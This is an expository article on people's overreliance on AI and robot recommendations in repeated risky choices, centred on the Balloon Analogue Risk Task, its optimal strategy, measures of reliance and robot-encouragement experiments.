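# Overreliance on AI recommendations in repeated risky choices

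## The balloon task and the choice it poses

People who make repeated risky choices, such as bets or investments, can now get recommendations from a machine, and they sometimes follow them when they would have done better to trust what they already knew. Psychologists study repeated risky choices with simple computer games. One of the most widely used is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), in which a player pumps up a balloon to earn money and loses the money if the balloon bursts. Few experimenters have added a software recommender to this game, so much of the evidence about advice comes from related experiments with robot advisers, automated pumping, warnings, bets and learning tasks. The balloon game is still a good place to start because its rules are simple enough that anyone can work out what a good recommendation would be.

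The player sees a small balloon on the screen and can either pump it or cash out. Each pump enlarges the balloon and adds a fixed sum, often five cents, to a temporary bank. Each balloon has a burst point, the pump at which it explodes, which the player does not know. After 20 pumps at five cents each, the temporary bank holds a dollar. Cashing out moves the dollar to a permanent bank, where later bursts cannot affect it. A 21st pump either raises the dollar to $1.05 or, if the balloon bursts, loses it. After a burst or a cash-out, a new balloon appears and the temporary bank resets to zero. There are usually 30 balloons in all.

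Lejuez, Richards and colleagues (2002) introduced the balloon task in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* and tested it on 86 people. Psychologists commonly measured willingness to take risks with questionnaires, which depend on what people report about themselves. In the balloon task, people take small but real risks, and the number of pumps is the measure. The researchers hoped that people who pumped the most would also take the most risks outside the laboratory.

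### How many pumps are worth taking

Players are told little about the odds, but the program follows a definite rule. The usual version, described in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models* (Pleskac, 2004), allows at most 128 pumps, each equally likely to be the burst point. If each pump counts as one point, the best policy can be derived from this rule in a few lines.

Suppose the player settles on a plan of k pumps. The balloon survives the plan only if its burst point lies above k, and 128 − k of the 128 possible burst points do. The plan therefore pays k points with probability (128 − k)/128 and nothing otherwise, so on average it earns

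k(128 − k)/128.

A larger k raises the prize but lowers the chance of getting it. The factors k and 128 − k always add up to 128, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the average is highest at k = 64. A plan of 64 pumps averages 32 points a balloon, and a plan of 30 pumps averages about 23. The expression also equals 32 − (64 − k)²/128, so missing 64 by ten pumps in either direction lowers the average by less than a point, while missing it by 34 lowers it by about nine.

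Calculating one pump at a time gives the same answer and is closer to how the player faces the choice. Before pump i, the temporary bank holds i − 1 points and 129 − i possible burst points remain. The player loses i − 1 points with probability 1/(129 − i) and gains one point with probability (128 − i)/(129 − i). The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when 128 − i is greater than i − 1, which holds through pump 64. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) gives the expected net gain as (1290 − 20i)/(129 − i) for a version that awards ten points per pump, and this also turns negative after pump 64.

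| Planned pumps | Chance the balloon survives | Average points per balloon | Average value of one more pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 9.2 | +0.91 |
| 30 | 77% | 23.0 | +0.68 |
| 50 | 61% | 30.5 | +0.35 |
| 64 | 50% | 32.0 | −0.02 |
| 80 | 38% | 30.0 | −0.69 |
| 98 | 23% | 23.0 | −2.30 |

Aiming for 64 pumps on every balloon earns the most on average, but the total varies widely. Over 30 balloons, this plan earns an average of 960 points with a standard deviation of about 175, while always aiming for 30 pumps earns an average of 689 with a standard deviation of about 70. Someone who dislikes swings therefore has some reason to stop short of 64. A recommender that knew the rule but not the individual burst points could do no better than to propose 64 pumps every time, and players who followed its advice would still burst half of their balloons.

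### The adjusted pump score

Researchers usually summarize a player's results with the adjusted pump score, the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. They leave out the burst balloons because a burst hides how many pumps the player intended. If a balloon explodes on pump 12, the player might have meant to stop at 15 or at 70. But the more pumps a player intends, the more likely the balloon is to burst and be left out of the average. Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues (2008), in *Development of an Automatic Response Mode to Improve the Clinical Utility*, showed formally that the score is biased.

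A player who plans 30 pumps on half of the balloons and 90 on the other half has an average plan of 60 but an adjusted score of about 47, because about 77% of the short plans survive and only 30% of the long ones. Including the burst balloons at the pump where they burst would lower the score further, to about 43. More generally, if burst points are spread evenly over 1 to 128 and the player's plans do not depend on them, the adjusted score equals m − v/(128 − m), where m is the average plan and v is the variance of the plans. The score is therefore unbiased for a player who makes the same plan every time. In an experiment with advice, a recommender that only made someone's plans more even would raise the adjusted score without making that person bolder on average.

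One remedy is to ask players for their plan. Pleskac and colleagues had players state at the start of each balloon how many pumps they wanted and then watch the computer carry them out, so the plan was recorded even when the balloon burst. This changes the task somewhat, because players no longer make decisions while the balloon grows. Young and McCoy (2018), in *Variations on the balloon analogue risk task*, instead used censored regression, which treats a burst at pump 12 as evidence that the player meant to go at least that far. Balloon sizes in their task ran to 3,400, and by this method they estimated that players cashed out at about 845. Dropping the burst balloons lowered the estimate by 146.

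### How far people actually pump

People mostly stop far too early. Young and McCoy report that players in the original experiment, by Lejuez and colleagues, pumped the 128-pump balloon about 28 times, or 44% of the optimum. Players came much closer on the experiment's two riskier balloons, averaging 11 and 3.5 pumps against optima of 16 and 4. Liu and colleagues' 23 Beijing students averaged 29 pumps and cashed out about 74% of their balloons. At ten points a pump, they earned about 206 points per balloon, while the best plan would have averaged 320. Among the 184 children and adolescents in Lorenz and Kray's *Explore with Me* (2022), averages by year of age ranged from about 22 to 31 pumps.

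The bias in the score cannot explain a gap this wide. Even if a player's plans varied with a standard deviation of 25 pumps, a large spread, an adjusted score of 28 would correspond to an average plan of only about 35. Young and McCoy still found early stopping on the least risky balloons after correcting for the bias. They also tested whether players stop early because pumping is tiring, but students who pressed a key for every increment stopped slightly later than students who watched the balloon inflate by itself. To test whether players stop early to finish the session sooner, they made every balloon take the same time whatever the player did, and people cashed out at about the same size as before. Seeing the burst did make a difference. Students who learned only at the end of the trial whether the balloon had popped let it grow to about 1,075 units, compared with 846 for those who saw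 it vanish, although the two groups behaved much alike by the end of the session.

Stakes and information also affect how much risk players take. Young and McCoy cite an experiment in which players averaged 48 pumps at one cent a pump, 37 at five cents and 31 at 25 cents. Pleskac and colleagues found that players took more risks after learning the best strategy and seeing full feedback on every balloon, which is about the simplest form that advice can take in this task. Young and McCoy report that these informed players reached an adjusted score of 56, against 33 in a later experiment that also automated the pumping but did not reveal the optimum. Less information may be enough to increase risk-taking, though. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The moderating role of legal emotions in the relationship between sensation seeking*, told students only that a balloon could explode anywhere between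 1 and 128 pumps, and the students averaged 59. Each pump in that experiment paid a hundredth of a yuan, so the tiny stake may partly explain the result.

Most players make well under 64 pumps, so encouraging them to pump more usually raises their earnings. *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game* describes the problem as confounding, since success in the game and willingness to take risks rise together. If a player pumps more after a recommendation, an experimenter cannot tell from that alone whether the player has become reckless or started to play better.

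### What the scores predict

In Lejuez and colleagues' first results, players who pumped more scored higher on sensation seeking and impulsivity, and reported taking more risks involving addiction, health and safety. Scores on the task accounted for some differences in those behaviours that questionnaires and demographics did not. Pleskac lists the habits that early studies linked to the score, including drinking, smoking, gambling, unprotected sex and stealing.

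The pooled evidence is much weaker. The 2014 meta-analysis *Individual differences in risky decision making*, by Lauriola and colleagues, combined 22 studies with 2,120 participants and found correlations of 0.14 with sensation seeking and 0.10 with impulsivity. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* (Frey, Pantoja and Lob, 2026) covered 220 studies and 51,932 participants. It found a correlation of 0.00 with other measures of risk-taking and an external validity, roughly the link with behaviour outside the task, of 0.02. Scores from two sessions with the same person correlated at 0.54, so the task does measure something fairly steady about how a person plays, but that does not seem to be a general appetite for risk.

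Single studies still find large effects, such as the correlation of 0.49 with sensation seeking that Wang and colleagues found among 104 students, but Frey and colleagues' pooled figure for sensation seeking and impulsivity together is 0.07. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (2026), however, cites a large comparison in which the balloon task tracked self-reported risk-taking better than any other behavioural measure did. Outperforming those measures may mean little, since Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found behavioural measures less stable than self-reports and little agreement between measures of different kinds. Steiner and Frey, in work that the University of Basel (2021) summarised, concluded that repairing existing tasks will not produce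 valid measures and that designers should start from the real-life behaviour they want to capture.

The weak correlations are only a limited problem for research on advice. An experimenter who compares players with and without a recommender needs the balloon task only as a repeated choice with a calculable best answer, and it is one however well the score measures personality. The correlations do weaken any inference from "the advice made people pump more" to "the advice would make them take more risks in life".

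### Why one choice leads to the next

The balloon task differs from a list of separate gambles in two ways. First, each successive pump on a balloon carries more risk for the same one-point reward. The first pump has a 1 in 128 chance of bursting the balloon and puts no points at stake, while the 64th has a 1 in 65 chance and puts 63 points at stake. Second, what happens on one balloon affects how the player treats the next, because most players can learn the odds only from experience.

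Players learn a balloon's exact burst point if it bursts, but if they cash out first, they learn only that it would have taken more pumps to burst. A cautious player can therefore finish all 30 balloons without learning that 60 pumps would have been a reasonable target.

Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez modelled this learning in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task* (2005). In their best model players revise their beliefs sensibly after each balloon but start from a mistake: they treat the chance of a burst as the same on every pump. Cavanagh, Neville and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Risky Decision-Making Among Seniors Reflect Increased Reward Sensitivity*, set out the arithmetic. The player's estimate of the burst chance is

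1 − (a + successful pumps so far)/(m + all pumps so far),

where a and m stand for the beliefs the player brought along. With a = 49 and m = 50, the player begins by expecting one pump in 50 to burst the balloon. If the first balloon survives 30 pumps, the estimate falls to 1 in 80. If it bursts on the tenth pump instead, the estimate rises to 1 in 30. For a player who simply maximises average earnings under this belief, the target is close to one divided by the estimate, so one early burst cuts it from about 50 pumps to about 30. (These starting values are only an illustration; the researchers estimate them for each player.)

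The details of such models are less certain than the general picture. Zhou, Myung and Pitt point out in *The Scaled Target Learning Model* that learning from wins and losses across balloons has been hard to model. Still, Liu and colleagues got a compatible result with a different method. They split their players at the median into a cautious half and a bold half, and estimated what each responded to. The cautious half gave more weight to whether the previous balloon had burst, while the bold half gave more weight to the number of pumps on the current one.

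In Wallsten and colleagues' model, players also choose a target before they begin to pump. If that is right, the timing of advice should matter, because a player who receives a recommendation partway through a balloon already has a plan. Being watched may also affect players' choices. Lorenz and Kray led their young players to believe that a peer was watching by webcam, and the players took fewer risks, though the supposed peer gave no advice. An experiment with a robot adviser therefore needs a comparison in which the robot is present but silent.

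The best number of pumps depends on the burst rule, which some experimenters change. Cavanagh and colleagues gave every pump the same chance of bursting the balloon, 2.5% in one block and 5% in another, and told players which block they were in. Average earnings then peak at 39 or 40 pumps in the safer block and at 19 or 20 in the riskier one, so advice to pump 64 times would be poor in both.

### Related tasks, and terms for advice

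Two similar tasks often appear in the same literature as the balloon task. In the Columbia Card Task, which Millisecond's *Risk Taking* test library credits to Figner and colleagues (2009), a player turns over face-down cards for points until they stop or a loss card ends the round and takes points away. The player can see how many loss cards there are and how much each kind of card is worth. These amounts vary from round to round, so researchers can separate their effects. In the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, which the library credits to Crosetto and Filippin (2013), the player decides how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box earns a fixed sum, but the player earns nothing if one of the collected boxes contains the single hidden bomb. Collecting k boxes earns k(100 − k)/100 times that sum on average, which is highest at k = 50. The arithmetic is the same as in the balloon task, except that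 the player can see the odds.

Any of these games can include a *recommender*, which is software or a robot that suggests what the person should choose next. *Reliance* is how much the person's choice depends on that recommendation. *Overreliance* is following a recommendation when the person's own information supported a better choice, though researchers use different benchmarks for "better". *Underreliance* is rejecting a recommendation that would have improved the choice.

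Judging whether advice helps also requires knowing who made the decision. In a *human-only* decision, a person chooses without advice. In an *AI-only* decision, a machine chooses by itself, as when a language model plays the balloon task. In a *joint* decision, a person receives the machine's advice and then chooses.

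## When following a recommendation is overreliance

A player in the balloon task can lose everything on a balloon after following good advice, or win after following bad advice. For example, a player might plan to pump 30 times, while a recommender suggests 64, the plan with the highest average earnings. On half of the balloons, following the advice earns the player 64 points instead of 30. On about 27%, the balloon bursts between pump 31 and pump 64, and the player earns nothing instead of 30. On the other 23%, the balloon bursts so early that the player earns nothing under either plan. Advice to pump 100 times is worse on average than the player's own plan, but following it earns 100 points instead of 30 on 22% of balloons.

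Luck still affects the score over a full session. Over 30 balloons, always pumping 100 times earns an average of 656 points and always pumping 30 times earns 689, but the player who pumps 100 times still finishes ahead in about two sessions out of five. An experimenter who counted advice as wrong whenever the balloon burst would mislabel the best possible advice half the time. It is safer to judge a choice by its average earnings under the rule that sets the burst points.

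Whether a player is overrelying on a recommendation depends on the player's own information. The experimenter knows the odds of the balloon bursting and the player usually does not, so a player who accepts advice to pump 100 times may be choosing badly without being unreasonable. Overreliance is therefore easiest to establish when players know the odds or have watched enough balloons burst to estimate them.

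### How far to move toward the advice

When advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

A player who plans 30 pumps, sees advice of 64 and settles on 47 has moved 17 of the 34 pumps between the plan and the advice, a weight of 0.5. The table shows what this player would earn on average per balloon after ignoring, half following or fully following each of four recommendations.

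| Advice | Ignored (weight 0) | Half followed (weight 0.5) | Fully followed (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pumps | 23.0 | 29.7 (47 pumps) | 32.0 |
| 100 pumps | 23.0 | 32.0 (65 pumps) | 21.9 |
| 120 pumps | 23.0 | 31.1 (75 pumps) | 7.5 |
| 20 pumps | 23.0 | 20.1 (25 pumps) | 16.9 |

Moving halfway to the bad advice of 100 earns more than moving halfway to the ideal advice of 64, because the player starts too low and the bad advice is too high, so the two errors nearly cancel. For any advice A of 64 or more, the best weight for this player is 34/(A − 30), which is 1 for advice of 64, about 0.49 for 100 and 0.38 for 120. Putting any weight on advice of 20 lowers the result. A weight of 0.5 can therefore be too little, about right or too much, depending on the advice, so weight of advice alone cannot show overreliance.

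The measure is also unreliable when the first answer is already close to the advice. A player who plans 60 pumps, sees advice of 64 and ends up at 70 has a weight of 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dropped cases in which the gap was under five units and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. This gave weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts at once gave 0.55 for both. Weights from different experiments are hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way.

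### Relying too often and relying at the wrong time

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge reliance by payoff. They consider someone who has their own answer, sees the AI's answer and must choose between the two. The person's *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues compare this person with a rational decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right in each kind of case. That decision-maker's average payoff is the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the better of always using the AI's answer and always using one's own.

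Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. They calculate the most the person could have earned by following the AI just as often, but in the best-chosen cases. The gap between the benchmark and this maximum is the *reliance loss*, the earnings lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The gap between this maximum and the person's actual earnings is the *discrimination loss*, the earnings lost by following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which puts different experiments on one scale.

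Suppose a recommender in the balloon task suggests 64 pumps on half of the balloons and 20 on the other half, and the player must either accept each suggestion or keep a plan of 30. Keeping the plan every time averages 23.0 points and accepting every time averages 24.4, so the baseline is 24.4. Accepting only the suggestions of 64 averages 27.5, which is the benchmark. A player who always accepts loses 3.0 points a balloon, all of it reliance loss. A player who decides by tossing a coin accepts half of the suggestions, which is the right number, but averages 23.7 and so loses 3.8 points a balloon, all of it discrimination loss.

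Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for following recommendations too often overall, so by their definition the coin-tosser does not overrely. Under the broader definition used here, the coin-tosser overrelies each time the toss leads them to follow a suggestion of 20.

The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI answers to law-school admission questions and found that adding explanations did not improve results, which they suspected was because the explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy led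 to about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

Measuring losses in payoffs also gives trivial disagreements less weight than serious ones. A player who chooses 60 pumps when advised to choose 64 loses an eighth of a point per balloon, while one who drops from 64 to 20 on bad advice loses 15 points.

In Guo and colleagues' examples, nearly every case is unique, so they have to estimate the benchmark from the experiment's own data. Because that estimate can overfit, they calculate upper and lower bounds. In the balloon task, the benchmark follows directly from the burst rule. But the framework's rational player should be free to pick any number of pumps in this task, because a balloon player can settle between their own plan and the advice. With a plan of 30 pumps and advice of 100, choosing one or the other earns at most 23.0 points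 on average, while 65 pumps earn 32.0.

### Why people might follow advice too far

One explanation is that a recommendation becomes a default, and people dread being wrong after departing from it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this idea. Its examples are a judge who fears a backlash after releasing someone an algorithm marked as high-risk, and a doctor who skips a recommended test. The paper also derives the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, by treating the recommended action as the point from which people measure a loss.

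In the balloon task, a player can make two mistakes at each pump. Cashing out when the pump would have been safe costs s, and pumping when the balloon bursts costs b. A player who wants to keep the average loss low should pump as long as the chance of a burst is no higher than

s/(s + b).

At pump i, s is one point and b is i − 1 points, so the threshold is 1/i, which again makes 64 the last pump worth taking. Now suppose the recommender advises cashing out, and the player would feel a burst against that advice as an extra loss e. The threshold falls to

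s/(s + b + e).

At pump 50, the chance of a burst is 1 in 79. A pump at this point is normally worth taking if that chance is below 1 in 50, so this one is. But if a burst feels 40 points worse after going against advice to cash out, the threshold drops to 1 in 90 and the player cashes out. The player already knows the odds and has learned nothing from the recommendation, so better information about the recommender's accuracy would not help.

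McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss leads people to follow the advice more often and never improves the designer's results. The damage is greatest when a decision is hard, because a mistake is then likely whatever the person does. In some settings, any recommendation leaves people worse off than none. The designer can limit the harm by giving the more distorting recommendation less often, or by having the algorithm return "don't know" when it is unsure. In the balloon task, a player who pumps against advice to stop sees if the balloon bursts, but a player who cashes out against advice to continue never learns whether the next pump would have been safe. The model therefore suggests that cautious advice may be harder to defy than bold advice, although it cannot establish this alone.

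A different explanation is that people misjudge the odds. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe overreliance as a form of *base-rate neglect*, the habit of judging a case by the evidence at hand and forgetting how common the outcome is in general. They treat the AI's output as evidence and apply Bayes' rule:

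chance of the outcome given the AI's signal = (recall × base rate)/(recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If software that flags 90% of coming bursts (its recall) and 10% of safe pumps (its false-positive rate) gives a single warning before pump 30, the chance of a burst rises from 1 in 99 to about 8%. Cashing out would give the player 29 points, while continuing toward 64 pumps would still average about 38. But a player who forgets the base rate, and starts by assuming that a burst is as likely as not, puts the chance at 90% and cashes out. A player who mistakes the 90% recall for the chance of a burst does the same.

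People can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know when both rest partly on the same facts. The benefit of advice is the value of the new information minus the loss from using it badly. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a stronger one helps. Software that learns from the same balloons as the player would create such an overlap. Under Cavanagh and colleagues' learning rule, one early burst cut a player's target to about 30 pumps. Treating the software's equally pessimistic estimate as new evidence would cut it again, to about 23.

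Researchers can rarely distinguish between these theories using records of choices alone. Asking players how likely the next pump is to burst the balloon could help. A player who gives the right odds but still follows the advice is probably avoiding the discomfort of defying it, while one who overestimates the risk has misread the evidence.

### Separating right advice from wrong

Many experiments offer a choice between a few answers, so there is no distance to measure. A common alternative is the *switch fraction*:

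switch fraction = (final choices switched to the recommendation)/(cases in which the first choice differed from it).

Researchers count only disagreements because someone who already agreed with the AI cannot show any reliance by agreeing again. The simpler *agreement fraction*, the share of all final choices that match the recommendation, mixes the two together. Neither shows whether switching was wise. For that, researchers calculate separate rates for right and wrong advice:

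H = (switches to right advice)/(disagreements in which the advice was right)

F = (switches to wrong advice)/(disagreements in which the advice was wrong).

A high F indicates overreliance and a low H indicates underreliance. When there are only two possible answers, H is also called relative AI reliance, and 1 − F is called relative self-reliance.

Published studies define overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older scheme that considers only the advice and the final answer. Under that scheme, someone who was wrong before the advice, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as overreliant, even though the advice may not have affected their answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides harmful switches by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, as F does, while a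 formula in the review divides them by all disagreements, which gives a smaller number for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis also note that few experiments track how reliance develops over time, which is a serious gap for research on repeated choices.

*Signal detection theory*, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, turns H and F into two more informative numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. *Response bias*, written c, is the person's general readiness to accept advice of either kind:

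d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. The value of c is negative if the person tends to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, and such rates can easily occur in a session of 30 balloons with only a few wrong recommendations. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

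Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong and a strong tendency to keep their own answer. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, but people ended up right in only about 52%. They would have done better overall to accept more advice, even though they already accepted some wrong advice.

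A c below zero is therefore no proof of overreliance. The best level of acceptance depends on how often the advice is right and on what each mistake costs, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) spells out for the closely related task of catching errors in AI-assisted work. That paper defines overreliance as a standard too lenient for the stakes. Applied to advice, the rule is to accept a recommendation when the evidence in its favour, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

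(chance of wrong advice/chance of right advice) × (cost of accepting wrong advice/benefit of accepting right advice).

With the recommender that alternates between 64 and 20 pumps, the 30-pump player gains 9.0 points by accepting good advice and loses 6.1 by accepting bad advice. If good and bad advice are equally common, the threshold for accepting is about 0.67, so the player should lean toward accepting when in doubt. If three-quarters of the advice is bad, the threshold rises to about 2.

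### What a warmer message changed

An experiment on the tone of AI advice shows what an overall acceptance rate can hide. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults to pick the more populous country in each of six pairs. After each first answer, an AI message recommended the other country, and the participant made a final choice. Half saw a neutral message. The other half saw a warmer, somewhat longer one that acknowledged their perspective and called their first answer understandable before making the same recommendation. The task resembles the balloon game only in being repeated, since participants had no money at stake and each question had a fixed answer.

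People who saw the warmer message accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect. Harmful switching, from a right answer to a wrong one, rose from 24.2% to 32.3% of the cases in which it was possible. Helpful switching, from a wrong answer to a right one, rose from 26.3% to 39.4%. A researcher would need both rates to judge whether the warmer message was an improvement or a danger.

In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) fell from about 0.67 to 0.36, while sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.07 to 0.19. Mizrak and colleagues found no reliable difference between the message's effects on helpful and harmful switches, so the small rise in d′ may be chance. The extra helpful switches did not raise accuracy. About 64% of first answers were right, which left more opportunities for harmful switches than for helpful ones. If that share was the same in both groups, about 58% of final answers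 were right with either message, so both groups did worse after the advice than before it.

The paper stresses an important limitation of its experiment. The AI always recommended the option that the participant had not chosen, so its advice was right exactly when the participant's first answer was wrong. Participants could tell good advice from bad only by sensing when their first answer was likely to be wrong. To learn whether a friendly tone makes people less alert to an AI's errors, an experimenter would have to vary the AI's accuracy independently of the first answers. The warm message also combined several features, and any of them, or its length alone, could have produced the effect.

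Other experiments have found a similar change in how readily people accept recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time, and participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice affected how often participants followed it but did not make them detectably better at spotting errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, although their overall accuracy was similar to that of people who used a different design. Domain experts also required less evidence when they received recommendations.

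### Inferring reliance without a first answer

All of these rates require an answer from each person before they see the advice. Most experimenters get one by having people decide, see the advice and then decide again, as in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. But many real systems show the advice immediately, and committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that asking for a first judgment can reduce overreliance but is also known to produce underreliance.

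Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a statistical model that estimates reliance when people see the problem and the advice together. Their participants sorted blurry pictures into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, alternating between blocks with and without AI help. From the unaided blocks, the model estimates each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, and from these the probability θ that the person would have classified a given picture correctly alone. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it and switch with probability α when it does not. If the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is then

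θ + (1 − θ)α.

Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time with correct advice has an α of 0.5. Their final answer matches the AI's on 80% of these pictures, but they switch to the AI's answer in only half of the cases where they would have disagreed. A similar formula covers wrong advice. The full model lets α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and which of three AI systems of differing accuracy the person worked with.

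Tejeda and colleagues checked the method with a second experiment, in which 75 other people gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Their switching closely resembled what the model had inferred for the 60 people in the first experiment.

The approach is attractive for the balloon task because asking players for a plan at the start of each balloon removes the pump-by-pump decision. It would need some adaptation, because the model assumes that a person's unaided choices show what they would have done without advice at any other point in the session. Someone who has seen advice to pump 64 times can remember it on the next balloon, when the recommender is switched off. Using a separate group that never receives advice would avoid that problem, but would show only the average effect of advice, not which players changed their choices because of it.

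## Balloon-task experiments with a robot or software adviser

An ideal experiment on overreliance in the balloon task would have software tell players when to pump and when to cash out. It would record how much players looked at the advice and compare the earnings of people alone, the software alone and the two together. Researchers at Tsinghua University have come closest, tracking the eyes of 25 people who played a modified balloon task with a highly accurate machine. Players looked more at the value the machine recommended when the person led the team, and more at information about the machine's pumping when the two decided jointly. Both kinds of team did about equally well.

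In *Preferences for the Decision Weight and Accountability Assignment in Risky Decision-Making*, Xiong, Tsao and Ma (2024) report that in their earlier work on sequential risky choices, splitting the decision evenly between person and machine outperformed either one alone. But a fixed split is different from advice, which a person can ignore or follow completely. An even split may do well because it averages two errors, as when a plan of 30 pumps and a recommendation of 100 combine into 65. In the 2024 survey, 123 people imagined making a risky decision with an intelligent machine, and on average they wanted to keep between 60% and 66% of the decision for themselves, more than an even split would give them.

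Most of the other evidence comes from robots that speak scripted lines while someone plays. These robots do not calculate a number of pumps for each balloon, so there is no AI-only result to compare with the joint human-robot result. They are meant to influence the player's choice, unlike the machine in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), which takes over the pumping.

### Encouragement from a robot

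Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, divided 180 psychology students, most of them women, into three equal groups. One group played 30 balloons alone. Another played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper also made encouraging remarks, such as "Why did you stop pumping?", if a player stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon. Each pump was worth a penny, and the students took home what they earned.

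Students with the encouraging robot pumped the balloons a median of 23% more than students who played alone. They burst 38% more balloons but still earned about 20% more money. The silent robot made almost no difference to any of these results, so a robot's presence alone does not explain them.

This riskier play was hardly overreliance. The best plan under the burst rule is 64 pumps, so a robot that objects to stopping before 50 gives good advice, and the students who listened to it profited.

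Hanoch and colleagues found students' reactions to a burst more worrying. They divided the number of pumps on the balloon after a burst by the number on the balloon before it. Students playing alone became more cautious, with a median ratio of 0.81. The median for students with the encouraging robot was 1.13, which was not reliably different from 1. The researchers suggest that encouragement overrode direct experience. But a student who bursts a balloon while aiming well below 64 has mostly been unlucky, and pumping less on the next balloon lowers average earnings. Students beside the silent robot did not reliably cut back either (their ratio was 0.94), so the robot's words may not have been the cause.

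The effect on pumping is also less certain than the published statistics suggest. The researchers compared pump counts using Poisson regression, which in its basic form assumes that people in the same group differ only by chance. Balloon players differ far more than that. The analysis put the effect of encouragement more than 20 standard errors from zero. When several of the same researchers corrected for this problem in a later, similar experiment, their standard error for encouragement was about eight times as large. An error of that size would put the 2021 effect a little under three standard errors from zero, which is still good evidence but not overwhelming.

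### Adding touch

Ren and Belpaeme (2022) could not reproduce the effect of spoken encouragement alone in *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking*. Each of their 38 participants played four games of 30 balloons, in varying order. One game had no robot. In another, a Nao robot about 58 centimetres tall encouraged the player to keep pumping. In the other two, the robot gave the same encouragement and also invited the player to touch it briefly (with a handshake, a high-five or a touch on the head) or hold it on their lap. The adjusted pump score averaged 55 without the robot, 56 with speech alone, 62 with brief touch and 61 with the robot on the lap.

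These players had little left to gain from encouragement. If the balloons followed the usual rule, a steady plan of 55 pumps averages 31.4 points a balloon and a plan of 62 averages 32.0, a difference of about 18 cents over a whole game at a cent a pump. The measured profits fit this, at €8.48 without the robot, €9.53 with speech alone, €9.31 with brief touch and €9.36 with the robot on the lap, and the differences were not statistically significant. High scores may also explain why speech alone had so little effect. The robot was meant to speak up when someone stopped before 50 pumps, and people who average 55 unaided probably do that less often than Hanoch and colleagues' students did. The players received a €5 voucher for taking part rather than their winnings, which may have made them bolder from the start.

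The profit figures come from *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024). That paper reports the same number of players, the same ages and the same average scores as the 2022 paper, so the two appear to describe one robot experiment and should not count as two confirmations.

The 2024 paper adds an experiment in which 36 other people played three games with a plastic box instead of a robot. The adjusted score was 57 when on-screen messages only encouraged the players, 60 when the messages also asked them to touch the box, and 59 when a neutral message asked only for the touch. These differences were not significant. Ren and Belpaeme conclude that touch matters because it is social. That is plausible, but the box also lacked a voice and gestures, and they did not directly test whether its effect was smaller than the robot's.

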